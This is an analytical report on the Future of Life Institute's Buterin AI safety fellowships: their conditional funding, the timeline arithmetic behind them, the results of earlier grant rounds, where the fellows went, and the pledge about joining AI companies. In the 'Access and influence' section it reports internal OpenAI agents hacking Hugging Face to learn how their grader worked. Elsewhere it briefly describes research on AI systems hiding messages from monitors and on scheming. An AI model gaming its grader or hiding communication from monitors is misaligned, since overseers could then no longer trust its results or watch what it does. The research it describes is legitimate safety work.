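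In both cases, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) plans for the whole award but makes each further year conditional. Its 2025 accounts are consistent with this, as they show no long-term grants payable. If FLI had unconditionally promised five years to all five fellows in the class of 2025, at the end of 2025 it would still have owed them about $1 million, excluding tuition, unless the Beneficial AI Foundation had made some of the promises instead.

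### What the right to stop is worth

The right to stop paying is valuable to a funder who does not know how soon transformative AI will arrive. Suppose a five-year PhD award costs $250,000. The first two years cost $100,000 and produce only training, and the last three cost $150,000 and produce research. If timelines are long, the funder values this research at $400,000, meaning it would pay that much to get the same reduction in risk some other way. If timelines are short, most of the research comes too late, and the funder values it at only $50,000. The funder thinks the two cases are equally likely and will find out which is true after two years.

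| Net value to the funder | Long timelines | Short timelines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises all five years | +$150,000 | −$200,000 | −$25,000 |
| Can stop after two years | +$150,000 | −$100,000 | +$25,000 |

The student is worth funding if the funder has the right to stop, but not if it must promise all five years. The right to stop is worth $50,000 on average, because there is a 50% chance that it saves the funder from spending $150,000 on research worth $50,000.

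These numbers are invented, and they overstate the value of the right to stop because the funder is assumed to know after two years whether timelines are short. If it instead had a forecast that was right 80% of the time, a forecast of short timelines would still leave a 20% chance that the last three years would be worth $400,000, so on average they would be worth $120,000. Stopping would then save the funder only $30,000, and it would stop only half the time. The right to stop would therefore be worth $15,000, which is too little to make the award worthwhile.

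If the forecast is right less than about 71% of the time, the funder should keep paying whatever the forecast is, so the right to stop is worth nothing. Ord's range for the arrival of transformative AI is so wide that two more years of news may not narrow it much. But FLI has an advantage over the funder in the example because it can reconsider every year.

FLI's rule probably does not let it stop a fellowship because its own view of AI timelines has changed. The published conditions are about the fellow, so a PhD student who still works on AI existential safety with a willing adviser is still eligible. FLI might be able to refuse renewal anyway, but the fellow would have good reason to feel cheated, and future applicants would hear about it. Annual renewal is therefore a better safeguard against a fellow leaving the field than against AI arriving early.

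The same arithmetic applies to what a funder learns about the fellow. The table's figures would not change if "long timelines" were replaced with "the student turns out to be good at research". FLI should find the fellow's ability easier to judge than the future of AI because it can read the fellow's papers, though one page a year is little evidence.

### What the uncertainty costs a student

The funder benefits from being able to stop an award, partly at the student's expense. In the example, the student is sure of two years' stipend, or $80,000, and has a 50% chance of another $120,000, for an average of $140,000. A guaranteed $28,000 a year for five years would be worth just as much, and most people would prefer it because they have rent to pay. A university could therefore win the student with a lower but safer offer.

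Losing the award could also mean losing tuition coverage, and tuition is a large part of the cost at some American universities. The student might find teaching work or a place on the adviser's own grants, but either could leave less time for AI safety, or none.

Fear of losing the money can affect the research even if FLI never stops an award. A student who has to show progress every July may prefer several small papers to one hard problem that might yield nothing for three years. A one-page report probably creates little pressure of this kind, especially if it only has to show eligibility, though postdocs have more reason to worry than students do.

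A funder could make losing an award easier on the student by giving a year's notice. In the example, this would mean paying another $50,000 half the time, or $25,000 on average. If the student produced nothing useful in that year, the award would only break even. FLI does not mention a notice period on its fellowship pages.

### The pause in 2026

The Future of Life Institute decided to take no applications in autumn 2026, describing this as a pause to reflect on the programme and "reassess its direction for the future". It gave no date for resuming applications and told prospective applicants to plan accordingly.

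FLI has not published a reason for the decision. In the same notice, it praised its fellows for advancing critical research and joining leading institutions, and wrote that it was "immensely proud" of them. A funder would probably write that whatever it thought of the results. The decision could be due to shorter AI timelines, FLI's growing interest in advocacy, the quality of recent applications or something else.

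FLI also did not say what will happen to current fellows. The pause applies to new applications, so current fellows are presumably on the same terms as before, with a progress report due each July. That would be awkward for the class of 2026, who have up to five years of study ahead and a funder that is reconsidering the whole programme.

Closing a round is a gentler way to respond to new information than refusing to renew an award. It disappoints people who hoped to apply, but nobody has to leave a PhD halfway through. It also saves little money, since a class the size of 2026's, with three technical and two governance students, would cost $1.25 million over five years, excluding tuition.

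The delay may be harder to make up than the money, because FLI has run only one round a year. If it reopened applications in autumn 2027 on the old timetable, the next PhD fellows would start in autumn 2028, and their five years of funding would last until 2033.

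## What the grants have produced and where fellows have gone

The first Buterin Fellows started in 2022, so much of their work is still to come. There has been more time to see the results of FLI's earlier AI safety grants, which date from 2015, and another funder reviewed those grants in detail.

### The 2015 round

Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million in January 2015, shortly after FLI held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. FLI planned to award about $6 million of this in a first round of research grants, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy, which had followed the selection closely, judged that $6 million would not cover all the good proposals, so it added $1,186,000.

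FLI chose 37 projects in 2015. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives the total awarded as about $7 million, but its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. On its grantmaking page, FLI now counts only 34 grants from that year.

The subjects varied widely. Three teams studied how AI systems could learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Others worked on keeping autonomous weapons under human control or on the economic effects of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, planned to build toy models of an AI that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals. Some of these projects probably would not have met the narrower definition of AI existential safety research that FLI later wrote for the fellowships.

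Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to help a new field grow, and saw the round as the first attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. It warned at the outset that it did not expect to know with confidence how well the projects were succeeding, because their full benefits would depend on how the field developed over the long term.

Open Philanthropy published its review a year and a half into the projects. By then, FLI reported, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, a little over one per project. They had also organised or taken part in 87 workshops, but that figure is hard to interpret because it includes events they only attended.

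The reviewers' opinions of the projects are more informative than these totals:

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's opinion | Would they have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Especially likely to help the field grow | No opinion given |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | Unlikely |
| 6 on policy and strategy | It would probably not have funded them itself | Somewhat likely for at least some |
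| 8 within the effective altruism community | Possibly some minor benefit from including them in the round | Somewhat likely for similar projects |
| 2 for a rationality training organisation and its summer programme | Likely to be valuable | No opinion given |

These groups add up to 29, so the reviewers gave no such opinion on at least eight of the 37 projects. They thought nine projects, about a quarter of the total, were both promising and unlikely to have happened without the round. They had low confidence even in this judgement because they had not studied the projects in depth.

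Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its contribution had achieved. About eight of the projects had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But FLI might have funded some of the eight without Open Philanthropy's money by cutting other teams' budgets.

The review made Open Philanthropy somewhat more worried about relabelling, in which a researcher describes a project as AI safety but does work they would have done anyway. Counting papers does not reveal this, because a relabelled project can produce as many papers as a real safety project.

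Musk's donation required FLI to spend the money evenly over three years, so FLI issued its "multi-year" grants as a series of one-year grants. Some grantees said this made it harder to plan their research, hire people and get their universities' approval. Open Philanthropy called this a minor point. FLI still makes each further year of a fellowship conditional.

### How far to trust the review

Open Philanthropy had supplied about a sixth of the round's money, and its reviewers were partly judging their own work. Daniel Dewey, whose opinions make up much of the review, had helped FLI run the round before joining Open Philanthropy. Howie Lempel, the other main reviewer, had helped design the budgets of several projects. Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser who later co-founded Anthropic, had sat on the selection panel. FLI's staff also read the review before it came out.

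The reviewers were still fairly frank. Lempel thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. The reviewers mostly avoided naming projects, to protect the researchers' reputations, so outsiders cannot check which ones disappointed them.

The review also came early, when many of the projects were only halfway through their planned three years. Open Philanthropy did not follow up with rejected applicants, which would have helped to show what the grants changed. Amodei had argued for 11 proposals in the first stage of selection, and ten advanced. Of those ten, four won grants and the panel rejected at least four. Comparing what those two groups of researchers did next would be a small but useful test.

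### What became of the early grantees

Research done long before it is needed may turn out to address the wrong kind of AI. Open Philanthropy noticed that the 2015 winners included rather little work on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this had discouraged some strong applicants at leading institutions. Several winning teams worked on approaches that are now far from the mainstream. A Swiss laboratory, for example, planned to study "experience-based" AI systems, which improve themselves by making many small changes and keeping only those that work.

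FLI also funded research on the central question about its fellowships six years before it launched them. A 2015 grant paid one team to study how the AI safety community should divide its money between near-term and long-term work. The team expected direct safety work to be the better choice if human-level AI was coming soon, and theory and "capability building" to matter more if it was distant.

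Some of the grantees have had more lasting influence than their projects. Owain Evans led a 2015 project on how AI could learn human values and won another $225,000 in 2018. He now runs Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and has mentored many researchers. Paul Christiano, who led another 2015 project on learning human values, later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback.

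Two researchers supported by the 2015 round later supervised Buterin Fellows. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who led one of the funded projects, supervised two, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner* and *Johannes Treutlein*. The round also supported a 2016 workshop by Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy, which had Steinhardt as one of its advisers, thought the workshop had helped to build the field. Steinhardt is now a Berkeley professor and runs Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding advanced AI, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*. He supervised two more fellows, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Alexander Pan* and *Erik Jones*.

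Half of the eight PhD fellows in the first class had an adviser whom the 2015 round had supported. If those grants helped produce supervisors for the fellows, the benefit took seven years to appear. But FLI deserves only a little of the credit, because Russell was already a leading AI researcher in 2015 and one workshop is unlikely to explain why Steinhardt became a professor.

The smaller grants bought much less. AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive, received $49,310 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). The project expected the grant, with a little money from another funder, to pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. A year of a Buterin PhD Fellowship costs about as much as this grant, not counting tuition.

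### The 2018 round

In 2018, FLI spent another $2 million of Musk's money on ten grants, all focused on AGI. They ranged from $78,289 for an economist's guide to modelling superintelligent AI to $276,000 each for two other projects (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). Aguirre said at the time that the necessary breakthroughs might take 50 years, or much less now that so much money and talent was going into AI.

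One of the two largest grants went to the Governance of AI Programme, led by Allan Dafoe. The programme's plans included studying Chinese AI policy and whether countries could verify agreements about AI, both close to the subjects FLI later chose for its US-China fellowship. Evans used his 2018 grant to test Christiano's idea for supervising AI that is more capable than its overseer. The idea depends on breaking hard problems into small pieces, so Evans's team planned to test how well people could solve problems that way.

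The projects could last up to three years from September 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, so they should all have ended by about the time FLI announced its fellowships. FLI's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* summarizes what the ten teams planned to do but not what they found. There seems to be no outside review of this round comparable to Open Philanthropy's.

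FLI does not appear to have kept a close count of the earlier grantees' papers either. In July 2018, Conn reported that FLI co-founder Victoria Krakovna credited the 2015 round with over 40 papers. Open Philanthropy had already reported 43 when the projects were half finished. Probably nobody had updated the number, though the grantees may have published almost nothing in the following year.

### What the fellows have found

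The Buterin Fellows' research ranges from criticism of current training methods to studies of how AI systems work internally.

In 2023, Casper, Chen, Anwar and their co-authors catalogued the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, separating those that better engineering might solve from those built into the method. One built-in problem is that people cannot reliably judge an AI's work on tasks that are too hard for them. The group also proposed that developers disclose more about how they use the method.

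Pan and Erik Jones, with two colleagues, studied how the effects of a language model's outputs can influence its later ones. An AI agent used to attract attention on social media, for instance, may use the response to its posts to make the next ones more provocative. The posts get more engagement but also become more toxic, although nobody has retrained the model. Testing one answer at a time would miss this.

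In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues simulated small communities of AI agents that shared a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake. The agents had to limit their catch so that the fish could recover. Most of the models took too much and destroyed the resource, and only the strongest sometimes sustained it.

Usman Anwar of FAR AI and colleagues examined an AI agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They found that the agent had learned to plan ahead through trial and error, though nobody had built in a way for it to do so. Anwar describes this as the first evidence from inside such an agent that it can learn to plan. The result suggests that developers may need to look inside a system to find out whether it is planning.

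Most of the first class would have started their awards around September 2022, which gives these delays:

| Work | Published | Months from September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of human feedback | July 2023 | 10 |
| Feedback loops | July 2024 | 22 |
| Cooperation between AI agents | December 2024 | 27 |
| Planning in Sokoban | April 2025 | 31 |

The last three dates are conference dates. Researchers usually post a draft some months earlier, so the real delays were shorter. All four works came out in the first three years of a five-year award. The quickest was a survey, which needed no new experiments. Four successful works don't establish how long a typical fellow takes, but they show that PhD students can produce research before finishing their PhDs.

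Some of the results can be used sooner than others. A developer could test an AI agent for feedback loops as soon as the paper appeared. It is less clear how to use the Sokoban result until someone finds similar planning in the much larger systems that people worry about.

Some of the fellows' work will produce results only if other people take it up. Anwar led *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 research agenda of over 150 pages that sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Its 42 authors include three more fellows from the class of 2022, Casper, Jenner and Pan, according to dblp, a database of computer science papers. José Hernández-Orallo, who won one of FLI's 2018 grants, is also an author.

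Anwar has also changed research topics during the award. In 2022 he planned to work on how AI systems could learn constraints on their behaviour, as Jones reported. By April 2026 his main interest was whether people can monitor an AI's written reasoning. One of his latest papers proposes detecting messages that AI systems hide in ordinary-looking text by testing whether the text helps its intended reader more than it helps an outside monitor. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, is a co-author. Language models that reason at length in writing were not in common use in 2022. A researcher on a fellowship can respond to such changes more easily than one with a grant for a fixed project, which is an advantage over the 2015 round.

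FLI's own record of results is a poor guide to what the grants have produced. It lists 15 works by PhD fellows, but 11 come from Jin's laboratory. The list omits the research agenda and the Sokoban paper, and includes nothing from the classes of 2024 and 2025. FLI's postdoctoral page reads "No results to show yet", although the first postdoc's three years should have ended in 2025.

The list also includes work that an award can hardly have caused. One of Jin's papers appeared at NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference whose submission deadline was that May. Jin won the fellowship the same month, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Zhijing Jin, Future of Life Institute, Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI* (2022). FLI also lists a 2023 survey that Yawen Duan co-wrote, though it now puts Duan in the class of 2026.

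### Where the fellows went

FLI named 16 technical fellows in the classes of 2022 to 2024, not counting Duan. Recent information is available for seven of them:

| Situation | Number | Fellows and date of information |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | 4 | Erik Jenner, Google DeepMind (undated; joined February 2025); Johannes Treutlein, Anthropic (undated; joined 2024); Erik Jones, Anthropic (April 2025); Alexander Pan, xAI (March 2026) |
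| University post | 2 | Stephen Casper, Harvard (July 2026); Zhijing Jin, Toronto (2026) |
| Still a PhD student | 1 | Usman Anwar, Cambridge (April 2026) |
| Government | 0 | – |
| Nonprofit | 0 | – |
| Unknown | 9 | Cynthia Chen and Nisan Stiennon (2022); Caspar Oesterheld, Kayo Yin and Peter Park (2023); Luke Bailey, Angira Sharma, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Nandi Schoots (2024) |

Some of the nine are probably still students or postdocs. In 2024 Park was a postdoc in Tegmark's group at MIT and directed a small nonprofit, Stake Out AI, according to The Conversation's *Peter S. Park*.

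The seven fellows whose destinations are known all come from the first class, so they are weak evidence about later classes. The information on the first class is nearly complete. At least four of that class's eight PhD fellows have gone to work for AI companies, which FLI considers harmful on balance even when the job is on a safety team.

At least three of the four still work on AI safety, the field FLI was training them for. Jenner is on Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. (MATS is a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors.) Treutlein works on stress-testing alignment at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*. Pan does safety work at xAI while finishing a PhD. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) lists Erik Jones only as a "researcher".

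Treutlein, Jenner and Erik Jones were all at companies within about two and a half years of September 2022, only half the length of the award. Erik Jones had already begun his PhD when FLI chose its first class, but Jenner and Treutlein were just starting theirs. It is unclear whether those two finished. FLI presumably stopped paying them when they left, in which case it spent much less on them than a full award.

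This is partly reassuring for someone worried about short timelines, because a talented student may be ready for a full-time research job long before a five-year award ends. It also means FLI cannot count on the fellow staying in university research for all five years.

Casper took the academic route. In April 2025 he was combining his PhD with a research residency at the UK government's AI safety institute (Singapore Conference on AI, *Stephen Casper*, 2025). He was still a student when he gave a talk on 9 April about making safeguards for AI systems harder to remove (Casper, *Making Robust AI Safeguards Run Deep*, 2026). By July he was an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. According to his profile there, he "never has and never will work for big tech". He has also written for the International AI Safety Report, which brought his expertise to governments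 before he had a permanent job.

Jin's career shows how one award can lead to the training of more researchers. She was a PhD student in Germany and Switzerland when FLI chose her, and she now runs a laboratory at the University of Toronto. FLI lists 11 papers from the lab. Jin is the first author of only the one from 2022, and other people led the rest, most of which date from 2025. Those include a study of why some language models that reason step by step contribute less to a shared pool than they could, and work on making models safer by changing how they represent harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin* also mentions research on whether language models lean towards democratic or authoritarian views.

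If Jin's students become safety researchers because of her, one award will have produced several researchers. Some of this benefit already shows in the students' papers, and the rest will come after they graduate, in many cases in the 2030s. Not everything on the list clearly counts as AI existential safety research, though. One paper examines how content moderation differs between countries, which would qualify under FLI's definition only as part of a plan to reduce existential risk.

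Researchers can train others without being professors. Jenner has mentored more than a dozen people through MATS and other programmes, and Casper has led a group of MATS researchers. Both can pass on skills in months, rather than over the years a doctorate takes.

### Would they have done it anyway?

The fellows were strong candidates before FLI funded them. Anwar had published at a leading machine learning conference in 2021 and Pan in early 2022. Several had already chosen AI safety. Treutlein joined MATS in the summer of 2022 and wrote a paper with his mentor as a result. Jenner had done research with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Chen had been an intern. The selection panel was looking for people likely to do well, so the fellows' later success is partly evidence that the panel chose well and does little to show that the money made a difference.

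Open Philanthropy paid half of each award to Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein, which makes this problem more concrete. It had its own fellowship and criteria, so it might well have funded all five alone. In that case FLI's half mainly saved Open Philanthropy money. Five half-shares are enough for two or three more fellows, so the effect of FLI's spending would depend on what Open Philanthropy did with the savings. The same reasoning applies in reverse if FLI would have paid in full. It would be wrong for both funders to count all five careers as their own achievement.

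The other three, Casper, Pan and Erik Jones, were not Open Philanthropy fellows that year. They were at MIT and Berkeley, where PhD students can often live on a supervisor's grant or by teaching. Without FLI, they might have done the same degree with less time for research or less freedom to choose a subject. That difference could still be large if the supervisor's grant was for something unrelated to safety, but it is much smaller than the difference between having a safety researcher and not having one.

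The award may have mattered more to fellows with fewer alternatives, some of whom may have had no other way to continue their safety research. The research statements of fellows who were already doing a PhD would be good evidence about this, but FLI has not published them, and applicants have an obvious reason to say they need the money.

### What a fair evaluation would compare

FLI's fellows have no ready-made comparison group. Open Philanthropy's 2022 class had six other fellows who received nothing from FLI, but they were fully funded too. Comparing them with the five fellows the two programs shared might show whether FLI's events and contacts were useful, but it could not show what would have happened to a student with no fellowship.

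The best comparison group for the fellows would be applicants whom FLI almost chose. If the panel ranked its candidates, those just below the cutoff should be nearly as good as those just above it, so later differences between them would be more likely to come from the award. An evaluator would follow both groups for the same number of years and count everyone, including people who left research. The people judging the quality of the work should not know who won. In future rounds, FLI could make the comparison more reliable by using a lottery to choose among borderline applicants.

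Such a study would need to measure several outcomes. One is the share of people still working on AI safety, though some would have done so anyway in the same jobs. Another is the time from application to the first result that somebody used, which would show how well the award suits short timelines. To test whether fellows had just relabelled existing research as safety work, an evaluator could compare each fellow's research with their earlier work and with the work of their supervisor's other students. If the topics are indistinguishable, the award probably changed little.

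The programme has too few fellows for ordinary statistics to show whether an award makes someone more likely to become a safety researcher. Suppose that 60% of good applicants would become safety researchers without an award and 80% would with one, which would be a big effect. A study would need about 80 fellows and 80 unsuccessful applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. FLI has named 21 technical fellows since 2022. It could pool its records with those of other funders, or interview fellows and applicants who narrowly missed out about what other offers they had and what they did next.

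FLI could also compare the fellowships with its 2023 grants to research organisations such as Redwood Research and FAR AI. A fair test would measure how much useful research each grant produced for the cost of one PhD award, and how soon.

The fellowships' full results are not yet known. The first class's five years end in autumn 2027, and a student who began in 2022 and took the median time for an American PhD would graduate in mid-2028. But FLI already has most of what it needs to start evaluating the fellowships, including the original applications and several years of progress reports. It could also find out quite cheaply what happened to the roughly 90 people it turned down in the first round.

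## The condition on joining AI companies

Anyone who accepts a Buterin Fellowship must now promise to give away half of their pay if they soon join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. At least four of the first eight PhD fellows took such jobs, so the promise could change what later fellows do.

### What fellows promise

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) considers joining an AI company, "even on a safety team", to be "a net negative for humanity", and each technical fellow must confirm that they know this. Fellows don't have to share this view, but they must pledge to donate half of their gross compensation each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options, if they take a job at one of these companies within two years of completing the fellowship. The money would go to a charity that both the fellow and FLI find agreeable.

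The pledge covers any company that is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and is not pushing for strong binding AI regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples, so other companies could count too. FLI doesn't explain who decides whether a company is covered, or whether a company such as Anthropic would stop being covered if it began to campaign for strict laws.

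The wording also leaves open how long the donations last, because the two-year limit applies to when a fellow takes the job and the pledge sets no end date for giving. It could mean donating half of the fellow's pay until the two years are up, or for as long as they stay at the company.

It is also unclear how the condition applies to a fellow who leaves early. Someone who joined an AI company halfway through an award might argue that they had never "completed" the fellowship, though FLI would presumably disagree. Summer internships, which are common among computer science PhD students, raise a similar problem.

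### When the pledge began

FLI has not published the date it introduced the pledge. *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced the first fellowships without mentioning a pledge. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, written by mmfli and existing fellows in autumn 2023, described no condition about later jobs alongside the funding. The pledge was in place by the last round, in late 2025.

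FLI therefore probably added the condition in 2024 or 2025. Treutlein and Jenner left for AI companies at about the same time, so FLI may have been reacting to where its first fellows went. FLI has not confirmed this.

The pledge should apply to the technical fellows in the class of 2026, and perhaps to those in the class of 2025. Earlier fellows accepted their awards on other terms, and FLI could hardly add a pledge later without their consent. Governance fellows do not take the pledge, so one could join OpenAI's policy staff on full pay.

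### What it would cost a fellow

Suppose a former fellow earns $400,000 a year at an AI company and pays income tax of 20% on the first $100,000 and 40% on the rest. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Because the pledge is half of pre-tax pay, how much the fellow keeps depends heavily on whether they can deduct the donation from their taxable income.

| | No pledge | Pledge, full deduction | Pledge, no deduction |
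|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Donation | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Taxable pay | $400,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Tax | $140,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| Left for the fellow | $260,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |

With the full deduction, the fellow still lives well. Without it, they keep slightly less than a postdoc on FLI's $80,000 stipend, who would have $64,000 after the same tax. Any fellow with no deduction keeps a share of their pay equal to 50% minus their average tax rate, so at an average rate of 50% they would have nothing left. Tax rules differ between countries, and some limit how much of a gift a donor can deduct, so many fellows would keep an amount between those in the last two columns.

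Stock can make things worse. If $150,000 of the $400,000 were shares that the fellow already owed tax on but could not yet sell, they would have $250,000 in cash. After donating half of that cash and paying $140,000 in tax, they would be $15,000 short before living expenses. If they could deduct the full donation, they would have $65,000 left.

The unspecified end date matters even more. A fellow who joined a company one year after finishing would give away $200,000 if the duty ended with the two-year period, but $2 million if it lasted through ten years in the job. Under the second reading, the fellow would keep more money by working elsewhere until the two years were over and then joining.

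The donations could also do some good. If the agreed charity funded AI safety students, $200,000 would cover a year of stipends and research funds for four PhD fellows, excluding tuition. In 15 months, the former fellow would have donated the $250,000 that their own award cost, also excluding tuition.

### Whether FLI could enforce it

It is unclear whether the pledge is a binding contract or only a promise. The fellow makes it in return for money, as in a contract, and its main terms are fairly specific. But the choice of charity is left to a later agreement, which a reluctant fellow could delay, and lawyers could dispute how long the pledge lasts because it has no end date. Courts in some places are also reluctant to enforce agreements that keep people out of jobs. FLI could answer that the pledge forbids no job and only makes some less profitable.

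FLI's fellowship pages do not describe a penalty for breaking the pledge or a way to check what a former fellow earns. By the time the pledge applies, the fellowship is over and FLI has no further payments to withhold. Compliance may depend mostly on the fellow's conscience and reputation. AI safety is a small field, so people would probably hear about a broken pledge.

### How the pledge changes the bet

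The pledge steers fellows towards universities, governments and nonprofits, where they can keep all of their pay. People who never wanted a company job lose nothing by taking the pledge, but it could put off applicants who want a high salary and applicants who think they could reduce the risk most from inside a company, though FLI's worry about money applies mainly to the first group.

Applicants have other options. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by November 16th* offers top candidates a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, as much as FLI pays. Anthropic funds and mentors safety researchers through its own fellowship, which has had more than 200 participants since early 2025, over 65% of whom have published work from it. If the pledge leads an applicant to choose Anthropic's programme instead, it has had the opposite effect to the one FLI wanted.

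There is little sign so far that the pledge has reduced the number of PhD fellows, which was already low in 2023. FLI lists no postdocs after 2024, as one might expect if the pledge deterred people who would soon be looking for a permanent job. But a drop from two to none could easily be due to chance, and FLI may not have listed everyone.

The restriction has a bigger downside if timelines are short. For a student in the class of 2026 who was already partway through a PhD and finishes in 2028, the pledge would discourage joining a leading AI company until 2030, the median year in Kokotajlo's forecast. The student would spend the two years before then outside the companies building the technology, or inside one on half pay. If AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, the student would still have eight years to work wherever they liked.

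A student who started in autumn 2026 and used all five years of funding would finish in 2031. If Kokotajlo's median date is right, the pledge's two years would begin too late to matter. The pledge could still discourage the student from leaving for a company in 2028 or 2029, if it covers people who leave early.

### Independence and the race

FLI wants a research community that is "free from financial conflicts of interest", and it refuses donations from AI companies itself. A safety researcher who owns stock in an AI company gets richer if the company grows quickly, which could make it harder for them to conclude that its next model is too dangerous to release. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a 2024 essay, argues that working long hours at a for-profit company, among colleagues on the same kind of pay, is also bad for a person's judgement about safety.

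The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of this but went to work for Anthropic anyway. In November 2025 he explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He planned to live so that he would be comfortable quitting or seeing Anthropic's stock lose value, though he recognised that some risk of bias would remain. The pledge would have a similar effect on a fellow, who could not get used to the full salary and would have half as much stock to lose by resigning.

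Unvested stock can be a strong reason to stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, and he said employees had to stay six months before their stock vested. He therefore gave up his Anthropic equity, although he still had some in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Other researchers who had resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably received their stock. Coxon's resignation shows that a researcher can put principle before money, but it doesn't show how many would.

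FLI also objects that its fellows would be helping companies to race. Coxon supports this in part. He said both OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals. He feared that the pressure to race would force it to do so later.

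Good safety research might speed up the AI race. The 2024 essay argues that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to customers. If so, a fellow could do excellent work on a safety team and still leave the world worse off.

Carlsmith disagrees, at least about Anthropic. He thinks leading companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He expects this good to outweigh the harm of Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also argues that a particular job can do good even if the company as a whole does harm, and gives as examples the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, whose work at Anthropic seems worthwhile to him.

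That last argument is the most relevant to fellows, because FLI's assessment covers all safety teams. FLI gives no estimate of the harm alongside the pledge, so it is hard to tell why it expects even the best of these jobs to be harmful. Jobs on safety teams vary a lot. Making a chatbot reliable enough to sell probably helps the race more than testing whether a model would sabotage its overseers, yet a fellow would owe half of their pay for either.

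### Access and influence

People who work at AI companies can study systems that outsiders cannot. In July 2026, internal OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how the program grading them worked. According to Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, about a thousand agents took part and coordinated on a message board they had improvised. An academic would have had little chance to test those agents beforehand.

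Researchers inside AI companies may also find it easier to get their ideas used. Carlsmith had written about AI alignment from outside these companies for years, and wanted to learn what it would take to put his proposals into practice and to work with the people most likely to do it. Working at a company could shorten the time before research has an effect, since a university researcher has to publish a method and then hope that a company adopts it.

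Joining an AI company can limit a researcher's freedom to speak. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, but he expects some friction and informal pressure. He also thinks Anthropic may already be absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could lead to groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. For that reason alone, a rule that sends a few researchers elsewhere has some value.

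Part of the dispute is whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark (2025) divided the field into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want to race. He wrote that the first group tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines. The pledge makes a similar distinction by exempting companies that push for strong regulation.

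Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign a 2025 statement against racing to superintelligence, and none did. An employee of one top company told him they would have signed but feared for their career. In reply, a commenter who appears to work at OpenAI declined to sign, calling the statement too vague to base laws on. The commenter did not believe that any colleague would suffer for signing.

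Several people rejected the division itself. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called it counterproductive. One commenter wanted to try for global coordination while also investing in safety in case it failed, and thought that a relatively responsible company should not stop on its own. Carlsmith similarly argues that slowing AI down makes time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He adds that companies can help slow AI down by sharing evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation.

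### FLI's own directors

Krakovna also co-founded FLI and is one of its five directors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*. She works on Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, according to MATS's *Victoria Krakovna*, and her research includes whether AI systems would scheme against their developers. Jenner joined the same team. FLI therefore has a director in the kind of job it tells fellows is bad for humanity.

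The pledge doesn't apply to Krakovna, because she was never a Buterin Fellow. FLI's assessment also concerns people who move from a fellowship into a company, and FLI might defend her position at Google DeepMind on the grounds that a long-serving researcher has more influence than a new recruit. But the same reasoning would justify some fellows in joining, since every long-serving researcher was once a new recruit. It is unclear whether Krakovna agrees with the assessment.

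Another director, Jaan Tallinn, led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in May 2021, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). That was before FLI launched the fellowships, and he may have sold his shares since. FLI's conflict-of-interest policy covers all five directors. FLI asks its fellows to give away half of what they earn from an AI company, but it does not ask the same of its directors.

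## What a five-year award is worth under different timelines

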